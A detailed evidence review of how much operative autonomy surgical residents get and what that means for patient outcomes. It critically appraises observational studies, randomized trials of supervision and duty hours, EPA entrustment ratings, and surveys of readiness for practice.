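British hospitals leave residents more fully on their own than the VA does. In *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, "unsupervised" means no consultant was in the operating theatre. At the VA, an attending was in the room for 91% of the operations in which no attending scrubbed in.

The study followed patients aged 60 or over at 77 hospitals for four months after surgery. Residents operated on 8,309 of them with a consultant in the theatre and on 3,056 without one. After adjustment, the two groups had a similar risk of death (hazard ratio 1.01, interval 0.88 to 1.16) and similar quality of life. Patients of unsupervised residents were less likely to need another operation (1.7% against 3.3%; hazard ratio 0.61, interval 0.44 to 0.84).

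The unsupervised residents' patients also had 58% less acute kidney injury, 45% fewer heart attacks and 27% fewer chest infections. These differences arose because consultants stayed for the sicker patients, not because their presence caused harm. Before surgery, the supervised residents' patients were more likely to have kidney failure (9.3% compared with 6.1%) and more likely to have a severe, life-threatening illness.

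Most of the gap in kidney injury remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' recorded illnesses, so the adjustment evidently missed a lot. If the unsupervised residents' patients were healthier in ways the records didn't capture, they should have died less often, and a hazard ratio of 1.01 could still reflect some real harm. The researchers think that selection is likely and warn against concluding that all residents can be left to operate alone.

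The study makes a less careful claim when it says its results refute concerns about deficits in British surgical training. Trainees performed the operations, but consultants decided when to leave. The results can't show how surgeons perform years later, when nobody makes that decision for them.

### Heart operations that went to plan

*Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes* (Kumar, Rao and colleagues, 2026) covers heart surgery, which is much riskier, at Royal Papworth Hospital in Cambridge. The residents were near the end of training and typically had at least six years of experience in cardiac surgery and more than 150 operations as the main surgeon under direct supervision. Between 2015 and 2024, they began 917 operations without a scrubbed consultant.

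Six of the 803 patients in the autonomous group died in hospital, compared with 12 of the 803 matched patients in the consultant-led group. Eighteen patients in the autonomous group and 19 in the consultant-led group returned to the operating theatre. Long-term survival was similar (hazard ratio for death 1.05, interval 0.80 to 1.37).

The comparison leaves out the other 114 operations (12.4%), in which a consultant scrubbed in partway because of a complication or to help the operation along. The hospital doesn't count these as autonomous. That definition makes sense in a logbook, but it biases a safety study by removing residents' difficult operations but keeping consultants'. A hospital deciding whether to let a resident start an operation needs the results of all 917.

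Eight deaths among the 114, a rate of 7%, would have been enough to raise the overall death rate to the consultants' 1.5%. That rate is high but not implausible for heart operations in which something has already gone wrong. With the 114 missing, the 803 operations are weak evidence that autonomy adds very little risk.

The groups also differed after matching, with consultants doing more combined bypass and valve operations (22.0% against 14.6%) and more operations on several valves at once (5.0% against 1.7%). Kumar and colleagues argue that their intervals exclude any clinically important difference, but the interval for a return to theatre runs from less than half the odds to more than double. Their analysis of emergencies had only 20 pairs and, by their own account, could not have detected a difference smaller than about 22 percentage points.

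In about one autonomous operation in eight, a consultant saw or heard that the resident needed help and took over. The good results were therefore achieved by residents with a consultant close by, and a hospital that gave residents the same autonomy without that backup could not expect to match them.

### A warning from hip replacements

A 30-day or in-hospital comparison can also miss harm that takes longer to appear. Howgate and colleagues followed hip replacements for a year. For operations in 2015–2020, repeat surgery was still more common after unsupervised trainees' work once the results were adjusted for the patients' age, weight and health (odds ratio 2.81, interval 1.35 to 5.87). Trainees with a consultant assisting did about as well as consultants.

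Infection or dislocation led to 14 of the 17 repeat operations in the unsupervised group, and the original surgeon can sometimes prevent these problems. But 17 is a small number, and the researchers tested three periods. In 2005–2010, only four of the 729 unsupervised replacements needed another operation within a year.

The remaining unsupervised operations seem to have become riskier, whereas they should have become safer if consultants were only getting more selective about when to leave. Howgate and colleagues suggest that recent trainees may have less operating experience than their predecessors. If they are right, a hospital that gave trainees as much autonomy as they had in 2005 would not necessarily get the same outcomes as it did then.

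### Studies that favour supervision

Unlike most of these comparisons, a meta-analysis by Snowdon and colleagues found better patient outcomes with supervision. It pooled 32 studies of clinical supervision, 29 of them in medicine. Supervised doctors' patients had a 24% lower risk of death (risk ratio 0.76, interval 0.60 to 0.95), and complications fell by 31% in an analysis that included the studies of paramedics. Snowdon and colleagues rated this evidence as low quality because the results varied so much between studies.

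The studies of direct supervision in surgery were more consistent. They found that supervision lowered the risk of death by 32% (risk ratio 0.68, confidence interval 0.50 to 0.93), and the researchers rated the evidence as moderate. For invasive procedures other than surgery, supervision reduced complications by two thirds.

A 32% reduction is much larger than the overall effect Kashner and colleagues estimated at the VA, although their estimates for chest and vascular surgery were at least as large. One likely reason is that the VA comparisons are between two kinds of close supervision, since an unscrubbed attending is usually standing a few feet away. Comparing a supervisor's presence with real absence should show a bigger effect. Selection could also have made the effect look smaller than it was, if seniors tended to supervise the harder operations.

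The older literature is weak. *A systematic review* (2013) is an independent appraisal of an earlier review that linked closer supervision to better results for patients and trainees. It warns that the underlying studies were of limited quality and that the reviewers may have missed some.

 The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the direction is plausible: a patient is safer with an experienced surgeon within reach than with none.

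### Fifteen years of safer surgery

Kashner and colleagues found that the odds that a VA attending scrubbed in rose by 5.1% a year, while 30-day mortality fell by 7.3% a year over the same period. These trends alone don't show that closer supervision caused the decline in deaths.

In *Declining Resident Surgical Autonomy and Improving Surgical Outcomes: Correlation Does Not Equal Causality*, Oliver, McFarlane and colleagues argue against the view that outcomes improved because attendings scrubbed in. They divided 1,346,461 operations on VA teaching services into three periods: 2004–2008, 2009–2013 and 2014–2019. Outcomes also improved in operations without a scrubbed attending, which would not be expected if scrubbing had caused the improvement.

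Outcomes also improved when residents operated. Among resident-primary operations, the odds of death fell by 29% from the first period to the second and by another 18% from the second to the third. The odds of a complication fell by 23% and then 28%. Patients meanwhile became sicker and older, with their median age rising from 60 to 66, while the operations stayed about as complex. Better anaesthesia, ward care or surgical technique could explain these gains, but attending surgeons scrubbing in more often could not.

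Attendings might have become more selective about which operations they gave residents as they handed over fewer of them, which would also make the residents' operations look safer. The rise in patients' age and illness counts against that explanation, but attendings could still have selected cases based on factors that nobody recorded.

The study also offers the best available evidence on whether hospitals could restore some autonomy. Residents performed 14.0% of these operations without a scrubbed attending in 2004–2008, compared with 7.8% in 2014–2019. Even in the earlier period, their patients did not fare measurably worse than those of attendings or of residents with a scrubbed attending. This suggests that VA attendings could safely have handed over more operations in 2014–2019 than they did.

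This is some reason to think that a return to the level of 2004–2008 would be fairly safe at the VA, but no reason to go beyond that level. This inference assumes that today's residents are as capable as those of 2004, which many surgeons dispute. It also may not apply to other American hospitals, where residents hardly ever operate without a scrubbed attending. *The resident as surgeon* (Kazaure, Roman and Sosa, 2012) reports that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases in a national database from 2005–2008.

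### Which patients residents operate on, and what they know

Black patients made up 19% of the resident-primary cases in Kunac and colleagues' data, but 10% of the cases that attendings performed. If resident autonomy adds risk, such as the extra returns to the operating room, that risk falls disproportionately on Black veterans.

Attendings don't seem to step back more readily when the patient is Black. In the resident operations that Kashner and colleagues studied, Black patients made up 20.8% of patients when no attending was scrubbed and 20.6% when one was. The racial difference arises earlier, in whether a resident operates at all. It probably reflects where people get their care. Hospitals with many residents give them more autonomy, and large teaching hospitals are often in cities with large Black populations. That explanation doesn't make the distribution fair, and a hospital that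 widened autonomy would add to the imbalance unless it did so for all its patients.

Patients often agree to a resident's involvement without knowing how much the resident will do. All the heart patients at Royal Papworth gave written consent to residents taking part, but a patient could do so and still expect the consultant to be at the operating table. The surgeon may not be able to tell patients beforehand whether that will happen, because an attending often decides during the operation whether to scrub in.

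Surgeons writing for the American College of Surgeons report that 82% of the public would accept residents taking part if they needed routine surgery. That majority may not hold once surgeons explain that the attending surgeon might not scrub in.

A surgeon could truthfully tell a patient that a senior surgeon will be close by and that, in the operations attendings choose to hand over to residents, deaths within 30 days are about as common as when the attending scrubs in. The surgeon should add that some studies found more repeat operations. The benefit to future patients is less certain. The same College article acknowledges that little data supports the educational benefit surgeons attribute to autonomy.

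## Experiments that changed supervision, hours or responsibility

Randomly assigning closer supervision can avoid the selection problem in the patient comparisons, where the attending decides who gets it. Researchers have randomized parts of medical training in at least three trials, but only one of these changed supervision, on medical wards. The other two changed working hours. Surgeons have also tried giving residents more responsibility in the operating room, but without randomization.

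| What changed | Where | Randomized? | Did anyone measure autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendings joined more of the ward round | Medicine, one hospital | Yes | Yes, by survey |
| Longer shifts (FIRST) | Surgery, 117 programs | Yes | No |
| Longer shifts (iCOMPARE) | Medicine, 63 programs | Yes | No |
| Chief residents ran their own operations | Surgery, one hospital | No | No |
| Attendings learned to entrust (OpTrust) | Surgery, one hospital | No | Yes, by observers |
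| Attendings rated residents' readiness (EPAs) | General surgery, nationwide | No | Not directly |

### Attendings on the ward round

*Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors, patient safety* (Finn, Metlay and Chang, 2018) reports the only one of these trials that randomized supervision itself. The trial ran for nine months on the general medical service of a large teaching hospital. Under standard supervision, attendings saw new patients with the residents, skipped the morning round on patients already admitted, and discussed those patients with the residents later in the day. Under increased supervision, they joined that round too. Each of the 22 attendings worked under both arrangements, in random order, so the comparison did not depend on which attendings were strict.

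The trial covered 1,259 patients. Residents and their teams made 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days under increased supervision (95% interval 76.9 to 104.0) and 107.6 under standard supervision (85.8 to 133.7). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.21).

Ciarkowski, a hospital physician who summarised the trial for colleagues, concluded that having attendings on these rounds does not improve patient safety. The trial was too small to support that conclusion. The error rate was 15% lower with the attending there, but the two intervals imply that the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer errors to 11% more. Patients stayed between four and five days on average, so if the 15% reduction is real, the attending's presence prevented one error for every 13 patients.

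The effect on trainees was clearer. Researchers timed 161 rounds and found that interns spoke for 55 minutes with the attending present and 64 minutes without, although the rounds took equally long. In surveys, 72% of interns felt autonomous with the attending present, compared with 91% without. Among the more senior residents, who would otherwise have led the round, the figures were 58% and 97%. Trainees also said they were less able to make decisions independently when the attending was there, but the researchers did not count those decisions. Attendings thought their presence improved patients' care.

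The result on errors probably applies least to surgery. If a resident orders the wrong drug dose in the morning, an attending who reviews the patient that afternoon can often still correct it, but one who returns to the operating room after the resident has cut the bile duct can only help repair it. Being present should prevent more harm in an operation than on a ward round. The result on speech and decisions seems more likely to carry over, because it reflects how juniors behave around the person in charge, and an attending at an operating table can take over as well as talk. The hospital's medical program also particularly emphasized autonomy, so its residents may have needed the attending less, or missed their freedom more, than residents elsewhere.

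Even on medical wards, the trial covers only patients treated during the study. Finn and colleagues did not test whether interns who talked more on rounds became better doctors.

### Longer shifts

The two trials of working hours were much larger, and both tested the ACGME's 2011 shift rules. Besides limiting interns to 16-hour shifts, these rules capped more senior residents' shifts at 28 hours and required at least eight hours off between shifts, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a research digest for doctors.

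In the FIRST trial, which Bilimoria and colleagues published in 2016, 117 general surgery programs spent a year either following these rules or working without the limits on shift length and time off. Among about 139,000 surgical patients, 9.1% in the flexible group and 9.0% in the standard group died or had a serious complication within 30 days. Residents in the two groups were about equally satisfied with their overall education and well-being. But fewer residents in flexible programs reported having to leave during an operation because of the rules (7.0% versus 13.2%) or handing over patients with active problems.

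iCOMPARE made nearly the same comparison in 63 internal medicine programs in 2015–16. In the flexible programs, 30-day mortality went from 12.6% the year before to 12.5% during the trial. In the standard programs it went from 12.7% to 12.2%. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the flexible schedules if they could rule out mortality becoming more than one percentage point worse than under standard schedules. The upper limit came out at 0.93 points, so the flexible schedules passed, narrowly. One extra death per hundred patients is a generous allowance, about five times what Kashner and colleagues estimated for removing scrubbed attendings at the VA. The flexible programs did not pass the same kind of test for readmissions or long hospital stays.

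Interns and their program directors disagreed about how the longer shifts affected training. Medicine Matters' *Education Outcomes in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine* (2018), on a blog from the Johns Hopkins medical department, reports that interns in flexible programs had 67% higher odds of being dissatisfied with the quality of their education and about two and a half times the odds of being dissatisfied with their well-being, though only 49% of interns answered that survey. Directors of flexible programs were much less likely than other directors to be dissatisfied with the time available for bedside teaching. Neither group was clearly right about learning, since interns in both kinds of program spent similar shares of their time on patient care and education, and their examination scores were 68.9% in flexible programs and 69.4% in standard ones.

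These trials changed when residents were in the hospital but left attendings free to supervise as they liked. They are sometimes cited in arguments about autonomy, which they didn't test: a resident on a 28-hour shift may make every decision or none. Both groups also kept the 80-hour weekly limit, so the trials mostly rearranged the same number of hours and can't show how introducing that limit affected residents. A written examination for interns is also weak evidence of whether a surgeon can operate alone.

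The evidence from FIRST most relevant to autonomy concerns the residents who did not have to leave in the middle of an operation. Staying to the end gives a resident the chance to do the whole case and lets the attending see more of what the resident can do, which might lead to more trust over several years. But the researchers didn't record how much of the operation the resident performed, and they measured outcomes over a single year.

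### Chief residents with their own operating time

*Structured Operative Autonomy* (Wojcik, Fong and colleagues, 2017) describes a one-month rotation at Massachusetts General Hospital that gave chief residents more responsibility. Each chief resident had reserved operating-room time, began operations with a junior resident assisting, and called the attending for the critical portion. This arrangement fits Medicare's billing rule.

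Eight chiefs performed 124 operations in the pilot year, about 15 each. Wojcik and colleagues compared 54 of these, all appendix or gallbladder removals, with 718 on the hospital's ordinary resident services. Complications followed 5.6% of the chiefs' operations and 4.0% of the others. Readmission rates were 3.7% and 3.8%.

The 5.6% represents only three patients, and one fewer complication would have given the chiefs a lower rate than the ordinary services. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds ratio for complications was 0.8, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.2, so the arrangement could have cut the odds by four fifths or tripled them. The other 70 operations had no comparison group. Because the pilot did not randomize patients, the hospital may have sent the chiefs easier cases.

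The American College of Surgeons reports that the chiefs' operations took 22 minutes longer on average. At the VA, residents without a scrubbed attending took no longer than residents with one, so much of the delay at Massachusetts General may have come from having a junior resident as the assistant. If all 124 operations took that much longer, the rotation used about 45 extra hours of operating-room time in the year. That is less than six hours per chief, which seems worthwhile if the rotation made them better surgeons.

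It is unknown whether the rotation helped. A year after graduating, all eight surgeons strongly agreed that it had eased their move to a fellowship or independent practice. But surgeons who had enjoyed a month of unusual freedom would probably say so even if it had taught them little, and Wojcik and colleagues had no comparison group. The rotation does show that a busy hospital can organise this kind of autonomy within the rules that surgeons often describe as the obstacle.

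Other programs have built similar services. The Hospitalist describes one that Jarman and colleagues set up for chief residents in 2011, partly so that the chiefs could follow the same patients from start to finish. In *Implementing a resident acute care surgery service* (2017), chief and senior residents managed a new emergency surgery service under attending supervision, and the chief guided junior residents through suitable operations. Both services were meant to give residents responsibility for a patient's whole care, not just the operation.

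### Training attendings to entrust

A program can also try to change how attendings behave without changing the schedule. The University of Michigan tried this with OpTrust, which taught attendings and residents about entrustment, a supervisor's decision to let a trainee do a given task with a given level of supervision. Observers in the operating room scored how much the attending entrusted to the resident and how ready the resident seemed, each from 1 to 4. Between 2015 and 2017, they watched 117 operations before the training and 108 after it.

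Attendings' average entrustment score rose from 2.32 to 2.56, and residents' average readiness score rose from 2.16 to 2.40. Both increases were statistically significant but small, about 8% of the length of the scale. There was no control group, so the scores might have risen anyway, for instance because people tend to do what they know an observer is looking for.

The two scores may also measure the same thing. Millar, Matusko and colleagues (2024), in *Faculty Entrustment and Resident Entrustability*, used the same instrument on 338 operations at four university programs and found that the scores were almost interchangeable (R² = 0.94). They suggest that helping attendings to entrust more may help residents progress faster. But attendings also entrust more to residents who are doing well, and an observer who sees an attending step back as the resident takes over may be scoring one event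 twice. A cross-sectional study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Williams, Karmakar and colleagues (2022), in *Increased Intraoperative Faculty Entrustment and Resident Entrustability Does Not Compromise Patient Outcomes*, looked for harm by comparing 8,890 operations at the same hospital from before and after the training. Complications were about as common after the training (odds ratio 0.98, interval 0.76 to 1.3), and repeat operations were, if anything, rarer (0.65, interval 0.42 to 1.0). The odds ratio for deaths was 2.23 (interval 0.87 to 5.6), which may well be due to chance but does not support the title's claim about patient outcomes where deaths are concerned. The similar complication rate is only partly reassuring, because such a small change in entrustment would probably have left complications about the same even if autonomy were fairly risky.

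Setting a goal before each operation might be an easier way to increase residents' autonomy. Meara, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 robotic operations at Ohio State in *Impact of case-specific learning goal on robotic-assisted surgery care delivery*. They found that residents with a specific, manageable goal tended to get more autonomy (a correlation of 0.66). But nobody assigned the goals, so the correlation may arise because more capable residents choose better goals and are also given more autonomy.

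### Rating readiness after each operation

The largest recent change in American surgical training is a new system for assessing residents. In July 2023 the American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons, introduced entrustable professional activities (EPAs) in general surgery. An EPA is a defined unit of clinical work that supervisors hand to a trainee once they have seen the trainee do it competently. There are 18, including the care of patients with appendicitis, groin hernias and gallbladder disease. Attendings rate residents on a four-level scale, separately for the work before, during and after an operation.

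The American Board of Surgery's *Evaluation & Management of a Patient with Gallbladder Disease* sets out what each level looks like. During the operation, the main differences are these:

| Level | What the resident can do | What the attending does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited participation | Identifies the anatomy with help; needs instruction for simple movements | Shows and tells |
| 2. Direct supervision | Places clips with guidance; needs redirecting to keep cutting in the right layer | Gives active help throughout |
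| 3. Indirect supervision | Reaches the critical view of safety and places clips unaided in routine cases | Gives passive help, scrubbed in harder cases or by checking in on routine ones |
| 4. Practice-ready | Changes the approach when scarring or unusual anatomy requires it; can teach a normal case | Comes when asked |

Suppose a third-year resident is removing a badly inflamed gallbladder. The resident clears the tissue well, realises that the critical view can't be obtained and says so, but needs the attending to work out how to remove part of the gallbladder instead. Afterwards, either of them can start an assessment in a phone app. According to Stanford Medicine's instructions, the resident answers two questions about the performance. The attending then chooses one of the four levels, rates the difficulty of the case and can add a short comment. The attending would probably choose level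 3, which includes recognising that the plan must change, because carrying out a new plan belongs to level 4.

The American Board of Surgery defines that rating as the level of entrustment the attending would grant next time, based on what the attending has just seen. Stanford instead tells attendings to choose the most accurate level of performance, so attendings may not all be rating the same thing. Under either definition, the rating doesn't record how much autonomy the resident had that day. Attendings now give a single rating, whereas the Zwisch studies rated separately how well the resident did and how much the attending helped. Those studies could therefore show how often residents were ready but lacked meaningful autonomy, which EPA ratings alone can't.

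The ratings then go into a profile that the program's competency committee can review. Attendings could use it to decide how much to hand over, which would help most when they have never worked with the resident. According to the American Board of Surgery's *EPAs for General Surgery*, residents who apply for its qualifying examination in 2028 must submit a profile, and in 2029 the profile must include at least one rating for each phase of each EPA. The Board will begin to set standards in February 2027, and might require particular levels from 2030. Until then, residents can meet the requirement whatever their ratings, and attendings are not required to give a level 3 resident level 3 supervision.

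Programs took up the scheme quickly but unevenly. *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025) reports 134,894 assessments from 349 programs in the first year. Residents' self-assessments made up about half of those in the Board's own app. Individual programs submitted from 1 to 1,525 assessments. Attendings often rated residents on gallbladder disease and other common problems, but severe pancreatitis had only 131 assessments nationwide.

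In *The Path to Independence*, Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues (2026) examined national ratings of 9,966 residents from July 2023 to July 2025. More than half of residents averaged level 3 or higher for the operation itself by the second year of training for soft-tissue infections, by the third year for gallbladder disease (52.5%), and by the fourth year for groin hernias and colon disease (more than 80%). These averages exclude residents with only one rating for the activity.

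A program could use these figures to spot a resident who is falling behind. They don't show that EPAs have changed how much autonomy attendings grant. Ratings would rise with each year of training whether or not EPAs had any effect, and there are no comparable ratings from before July 2023. A better test would use a separate record of who operated. If EPAs increase autonomy, the share of VA operations that residents perform without a scrubbed attending should have risen after 2023, most of all at VA hospitals whose affiliated programs submitted many ratings.

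Better ratings may not be enough. In January 2026, the American College of Surgeons described a study of cancer operations in which senior residents and fellows whose attendings judged their performance practice-ready or better got the lowest level of supervision in less than 25% of cases. These attendings did not lack information about their trainees' ability, though some of the operations were difficult enough that an attending might reasonably keep helping a capable trainee.

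### The missing trial

None of these experiments assigned surgical residents to more or less operative autonomy and then followed the patients they treated after graduating. LeCompte's small trial varied the autonomy of medical students joining blood vessels, but it involved no later patients. *Research Agenda for Entrustable Professional Activities Among US Surgical Specialties* lists practice readiness and patient outcomes among the subjects researchers should study, so surgical educators know about the gap.

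Such a trial would be difficult but not unreasonably large. In the earlier illustrative calculation, detecting a gain of 0.25 percentage points across graduates' first 600 operations would take about 225,000 operations, or 375 graduates, in each group. The FIRST trial surveyed 4,330 residents, roughly 870 in each year of training, so a trial of the same size would produce about 430 graduates per group every year.

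One surgeon's patients tend to have similar outcomes, so 600 operations by one surgeon are less informative than 600 by different surgeons. Even a weak correlation between patients of the same surgeon, assumed here to be 0.01, multiplies the required number of operations by 1 + 599 × 0.01, or about seven. The researchers would then need about six graduating classes to detect a gain of 0.25 points. With one class, they could detect a gain of about 0.6 points. Randomizing whole programs, as FIRST did, would probably raise these numbers further. Most graduates also take a fellowship, which would delay the results and might reduce the difference between the groups.

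Researchers would have to ensure that the two groups really differed in autonomy, because attendings told to hand over more operations might carry on as before. Reserved operating time, as at Massachusetts General, would be easier to enforce than such an instruction, and the Zwisch scale could confirm that the groups differed. But a month that adds 15 operations is a small part of five years' training, so a trial would probably have to add several times as many for residents' later patients to fare noticeably better.

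## Ratings and surveys of readiness for practice

Surgeons who think graduates are unready to operate alone have no trial that follows residents into practice, so they rely mostly on judgments. These come from surveys of the people who teach and hire graduates, residents' reports of how confident they feel, and the ratings attendings give after operations.

### Thirty minutes without supervision

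Much of the alarm goes back to *General surgery residency inadequately prepares trainees for fellowship* (Mattar, Alseidi and colleagues, 2013), a survey of surgeons who direct fellowships in fields such as weight-loss, bowel, liver and chest surgery. Of the 145 directors surveyed, 91 (63%) replied. In the most quoted result, 66% considered new fellows unable to operate unsupervised for 30 minutes of a major procedure.

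Other accounts of the survey give 43% or 42% for the same question, which asked directors whether they agreed that new fellows could do this. *Study suggests many general surgery residency graduates unprepared for fellowship*, 2 Minute Medicine's summary of the full paper, reports that 33.7% agreed and 42.7% disagreed. The 66% combines the directors who disagreed with the roughly 24% who took neither side. MDedge's *Surgical fellowship directors*, a news report of Mattar's conference talk, gives 43%. That is the better figure to quote, because directors who took neither side did not judge new fellows unable.

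Both figures are percentages of directors, not of fellows, and people who cite the survey often confuse the two. The survey found that 38% of directors thought new fellows took too little responsibility for their patients, but Lazar and colleagues report this as nearly 40% of the fellows. They also describe the 30 minutes as part of a basic operation such as a gallbladder removal. The question was about a major procedure, which in a liver or weight-loss surgery fellowship may be an operation the new fellow has hardly ever done.

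Directors rated new fellows' gallbladder surgery more highly, and 70% agreed that new fellows could remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery independently. It is still worrying that 30% did not agree, because this is a core operation of the residency that the fellows had just finished. 56% of directors thought that new fellows could not stitch with keyhole instruments, and 26% thought that they could not recognise the natural planes between tissues.

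Nonresponse can't account for these results. Even if all 54 directors who didn't reply thought their fellows could manage the 30 minutes, 41% of the full 145 would still not have agreed.

Memory is a bigger problem, because the survey went out in April and May 2012 and asked about fellows as they had been on arrival the previous July. By then the directors had watched them improve for nine or ten months, which may have made their first weeks look worse in hindsight. Directors also run the training that is supposed to fill gaps in fellows' preparation, so they may notice those gaps more readily than other surgeons do. In written comments, the directors named operative autonomy as one thing the fellows had lacked, but nobody checked this explanation against what each fellow had done as a resident.

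### Younger and older surgeons

A year later, *Are General Surgery Residents Ready to Practice?* (Napolitano, Savarise et al., 2014) reported a survey of American College of Surgeons members, split at age 45. Among the younger surgeons, 94% said their training had been adequate and 91% said they had been prepared to become attendings. Only 59% of the older surgeons thought residents' training was adequate, and 53% thought it prepared residents to become attendings.

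About one surgeon in ten replied (282 of 2,939 younger and 978 of 9,800 older ones), so the percentages are a poor guide to what the membership thinks. Older surgeons who had recently had trouble with a new partner had more reason than most to reply. The younger surgeons were judging themselves, and anyone who had failed early in practice was unlikely to be among them. Some of the younger surgeons had also finished residency before the 80-hour limit, since a 45-year-old surgeon would typically have finished around 2001.

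Half of the older surgeons surveyed estimated that a younger colleague had called them in to help with 10% to 40% of operations in that colleague's first year. That is a lot of help, although a new surgeon who calls for it is safer than one who doesn't. Nobody knows whether new surgeons needed less help in 1985.

Lazar and colleagues report that the older surgeons thought more than half of their younger colleagues were unprepared. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 53% who thought preparation was adequate, and, like the slips about fellowship directors, it makes graduates look worse.

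A much better survey of graduates found little sign of a crisis. For *Factors influencing the decision of surgery residency graduates to pursue general surgery* (2015), the American Board of Surgery wrote to everyone who graduated from US MD surgery residencies between 2009 and 2013, and 3,354 of 5,512 (61%) replied. Of those who had gone into general surgery, 94% were confident that they could operate independently, as were 90% of those who specialised. Only 7% of the specialists said they had taken a fellowship because they needed more training to feel confident.

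Mattar had argued that many fellows were making up for an inadequate residency. These answers are evidence against that, at least as a conscious motive. Mary Klingensmith, who presented the survey, concluded that specialty training does not result in greater confidence, according to MDedge's *General surgeons have high confidence after training*. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because residents who already felt confident may have been more likely to skip a fellowship. The graduates also answered up to four years after leaving residency, so some of their confidence may have come from operating since then.

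### Ratings straight after the operation

An attending who rates a resident within hours of an operation is judging a particular case and relies less on memory than a fellowship director does. Brian George, a surgeon at the University of Michigan, presented a set of these ratings in a 2017 talk that MDedge covered in *Study identifies gaps in surgical trainees' readiness*. In 14 general surgery programs, 444 attendings rated 536 residents after 10,130 operations. They rated the resident's performance on the five-step scale that includes "practice ready", and their own guidance on the Zwisch scale.

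Of the operations, 6,931 were among the 132 "core" procedures that residents are supposed to be able to perform safely and independently by graduation. Attendings rated first-year residents practice-ready or better in 12.3% of core operations, and fifth-years in 77.1%. Across all operations, the share in which residents had meaningful autonomy rose from 15.1% in the first year to 65.7% in the fifth.

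George's team separately analyzed operations from the last six months of training, for the five core procedures that attendings rated most often: removing the appendix, removing the gallbladder, repairing groin hernias, repairing abdominal wall hernias, and removing part of the colon. Residents were practice-ready in 84% of these operations, from 96% for the appendix to 71% for the colon. Yet attendings granted the highest level of autonomy, supervision only, in just 33.3% of the 357 ratings.

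If those percentages cover the same operations, then in at least half of them the attending thought the resident could have managed alone but helped anyway. "Passive help" can mean no more than assisting well, though, and most operations need an assistant. The overlap may even be a sign that residents can become ready without much complete independence. But a practice-ready rating for a resident whom the attending was helping is partly a prediction, and George's team had no way to check whether the predictions came true.

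The team also used a statistical model to allow for strict raters and difficult patients. A typical resident in the last week of training had a 90.5% chance of a practice-ready rating after an average core procedure (95% interval 85.7% to 94%). The chance was 84.6% with a more complex patient and below 80% for the harder core procedures.

The model's figures are higher than the raw ones partly because they describe the very end of training and partly because they assume a typical resident rated by a typical attending. The difference is large for removing part of the colon, where 71% of actual ratings in the last six months were practice-ready, but the model's estimate for a typical resident was 91.8% in a straightforward case and 81.8% in a complicated one. These estimates describe ordinary graduates, but patients may be treated by any graduate and so have more reason to care about the weaker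 ones.

George thought the most important result concerned the less common core procedures, for which residents were practice-ready in 74% of operations in their last six months of training. A general surgeon in a small town will do many of these procedures, each only a few times a year. When Ara Darzi, a London surgeon, asked whether residency should last longer, George replied that five years was already a lot to ask and that 20,000 hours should be enough.

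### Weak residents behind a good average

Each patient has one surgeon, so the share of residents who operate well matters more than the share of operations performed well. Researchers later used ratings from the same smartphone app to estimate each fifth-year resident's chance of a practice-ready rating, and counted the residents whose chance was at least 90%. The share of residents who reached that standard was 97.4% for appendix operations, 82.4% for gallbladder operations, 43.5% for abdominal wall hernias, 24% for groin hernias and 5.3% for removing part of the colon.

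Graduates outside the 5.3% may still be able to operate on a colon, because the figure counts only those who meet the 90% standard. Suppose every resident in one program is practice-ready in 80% of colon operations. In a second program, four out of five residents are always practice-ready and the fifth never is. Both programs average 80%, but none of the first program's residents meet the 90% standard, while four fifths of the second program's do. Yet only the second program graduates residents who can't do the operation at all.

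These results therefore depend heavily on the choice of 90%, and a standard of 80% might have produced quite different ones. Still, gallbladder removal and groin hernia repair are both everyday general surgery, and their results differ by almost 60 percentage points under the same standard. Residents average about 119 gallbladder removals and 43 groin hernia repairs over their training, which may account for some of the difference. Repetition alone seems to be enough only for the simplest operation. In *Relationship of procedural numbers with meaningful procedural autonomy in general surgery residents*, appendix removal was the only procedure with a definite target number for reaching meaningful autonomy, which was 25 operations.

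The newest national ratings, from the EPA assessments, are more encouraging. In the first year of the scheme, most ratings of fifth-year residents were practice-ready for 16 of the 18 activities, according to a 2025 paper by Lindeman and colleagues summarised in the American Board of Surgery's *GS EPA Annotated Bibliography*. But "most" can mean anything above half, so a program could fit that description and still graduate several residents who were not ready.

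### How confident residents are

Residents' assessments of their own readiness can look far worse than attendings' ratings. *Defining the Deficit in US Surgical Training* (Anderson, Payne and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey attached to American surgical residents' annual examination, which asked final-year residents whether they could do ten common operations without an attending's help. Of 1,145 residents, 7.7% were confident they could do all ten.

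That number depends on a strict definition of confidence. Residents rated their ability from 1 ("not able to") through "likely", "more likely" and "most likely able to" up to 5 ("definitely able to"), and only a 5 counted as confident. Residents who rated themselves definitely able to do nine of the operations and most likely able to remove a thyroid counted as lacking confidence. Only 19.6% of residents gave themselves a 5 for the thyroid, so the figure for all ten operations could not have exceeded 19.6%.

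Residents answered a gentler question quite differently. In 2012, 72% of 653 chief residents told Fonseca and colleagues that they would graduate with the skills to operate independently. The share of confident surgeons in these surveys runs from under 8% to 94%, and differences in wording and timing could explain much of that range.

Jensen, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Numbers*, tried to find out why confidence was low. For each of the ten operations, they took the share of final-year residents who felt definitely able to do it. They compared this with the share of cases that residents graduating in 2020 had rated as "supervision only" in the app, at any point in their five years. The two shares were strongly correlated (r = 0.84, interval 0.5 to 1.0).

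The table shows some of the operations. The last column gives the share of residents who reached the 90% standard, and it covers a different group of residents from the other two columns.

| Operation | Final-year residents "definitely able" | Cases rated "supervision only" by residents | Fifth-years with at least a 90% chance of a practice-ready rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix removal | 89.8% | 40.2% | 97.4% |
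| Gallbladder removal | 84.1% | 32.7% | 82.4% |
| Breast biopsy | 77.0% | 7.9% | Not reported |
| Groin hernia repair | 67.1% | 17.5% | 24% |
| Removal of part of the colon* | 26.5% | 2.8% | 5.3% |
| Thyroid removal | 19.6% | 2.6% | Not reported |

*The first two columns cover only keyhole removal of the right side of the colon.

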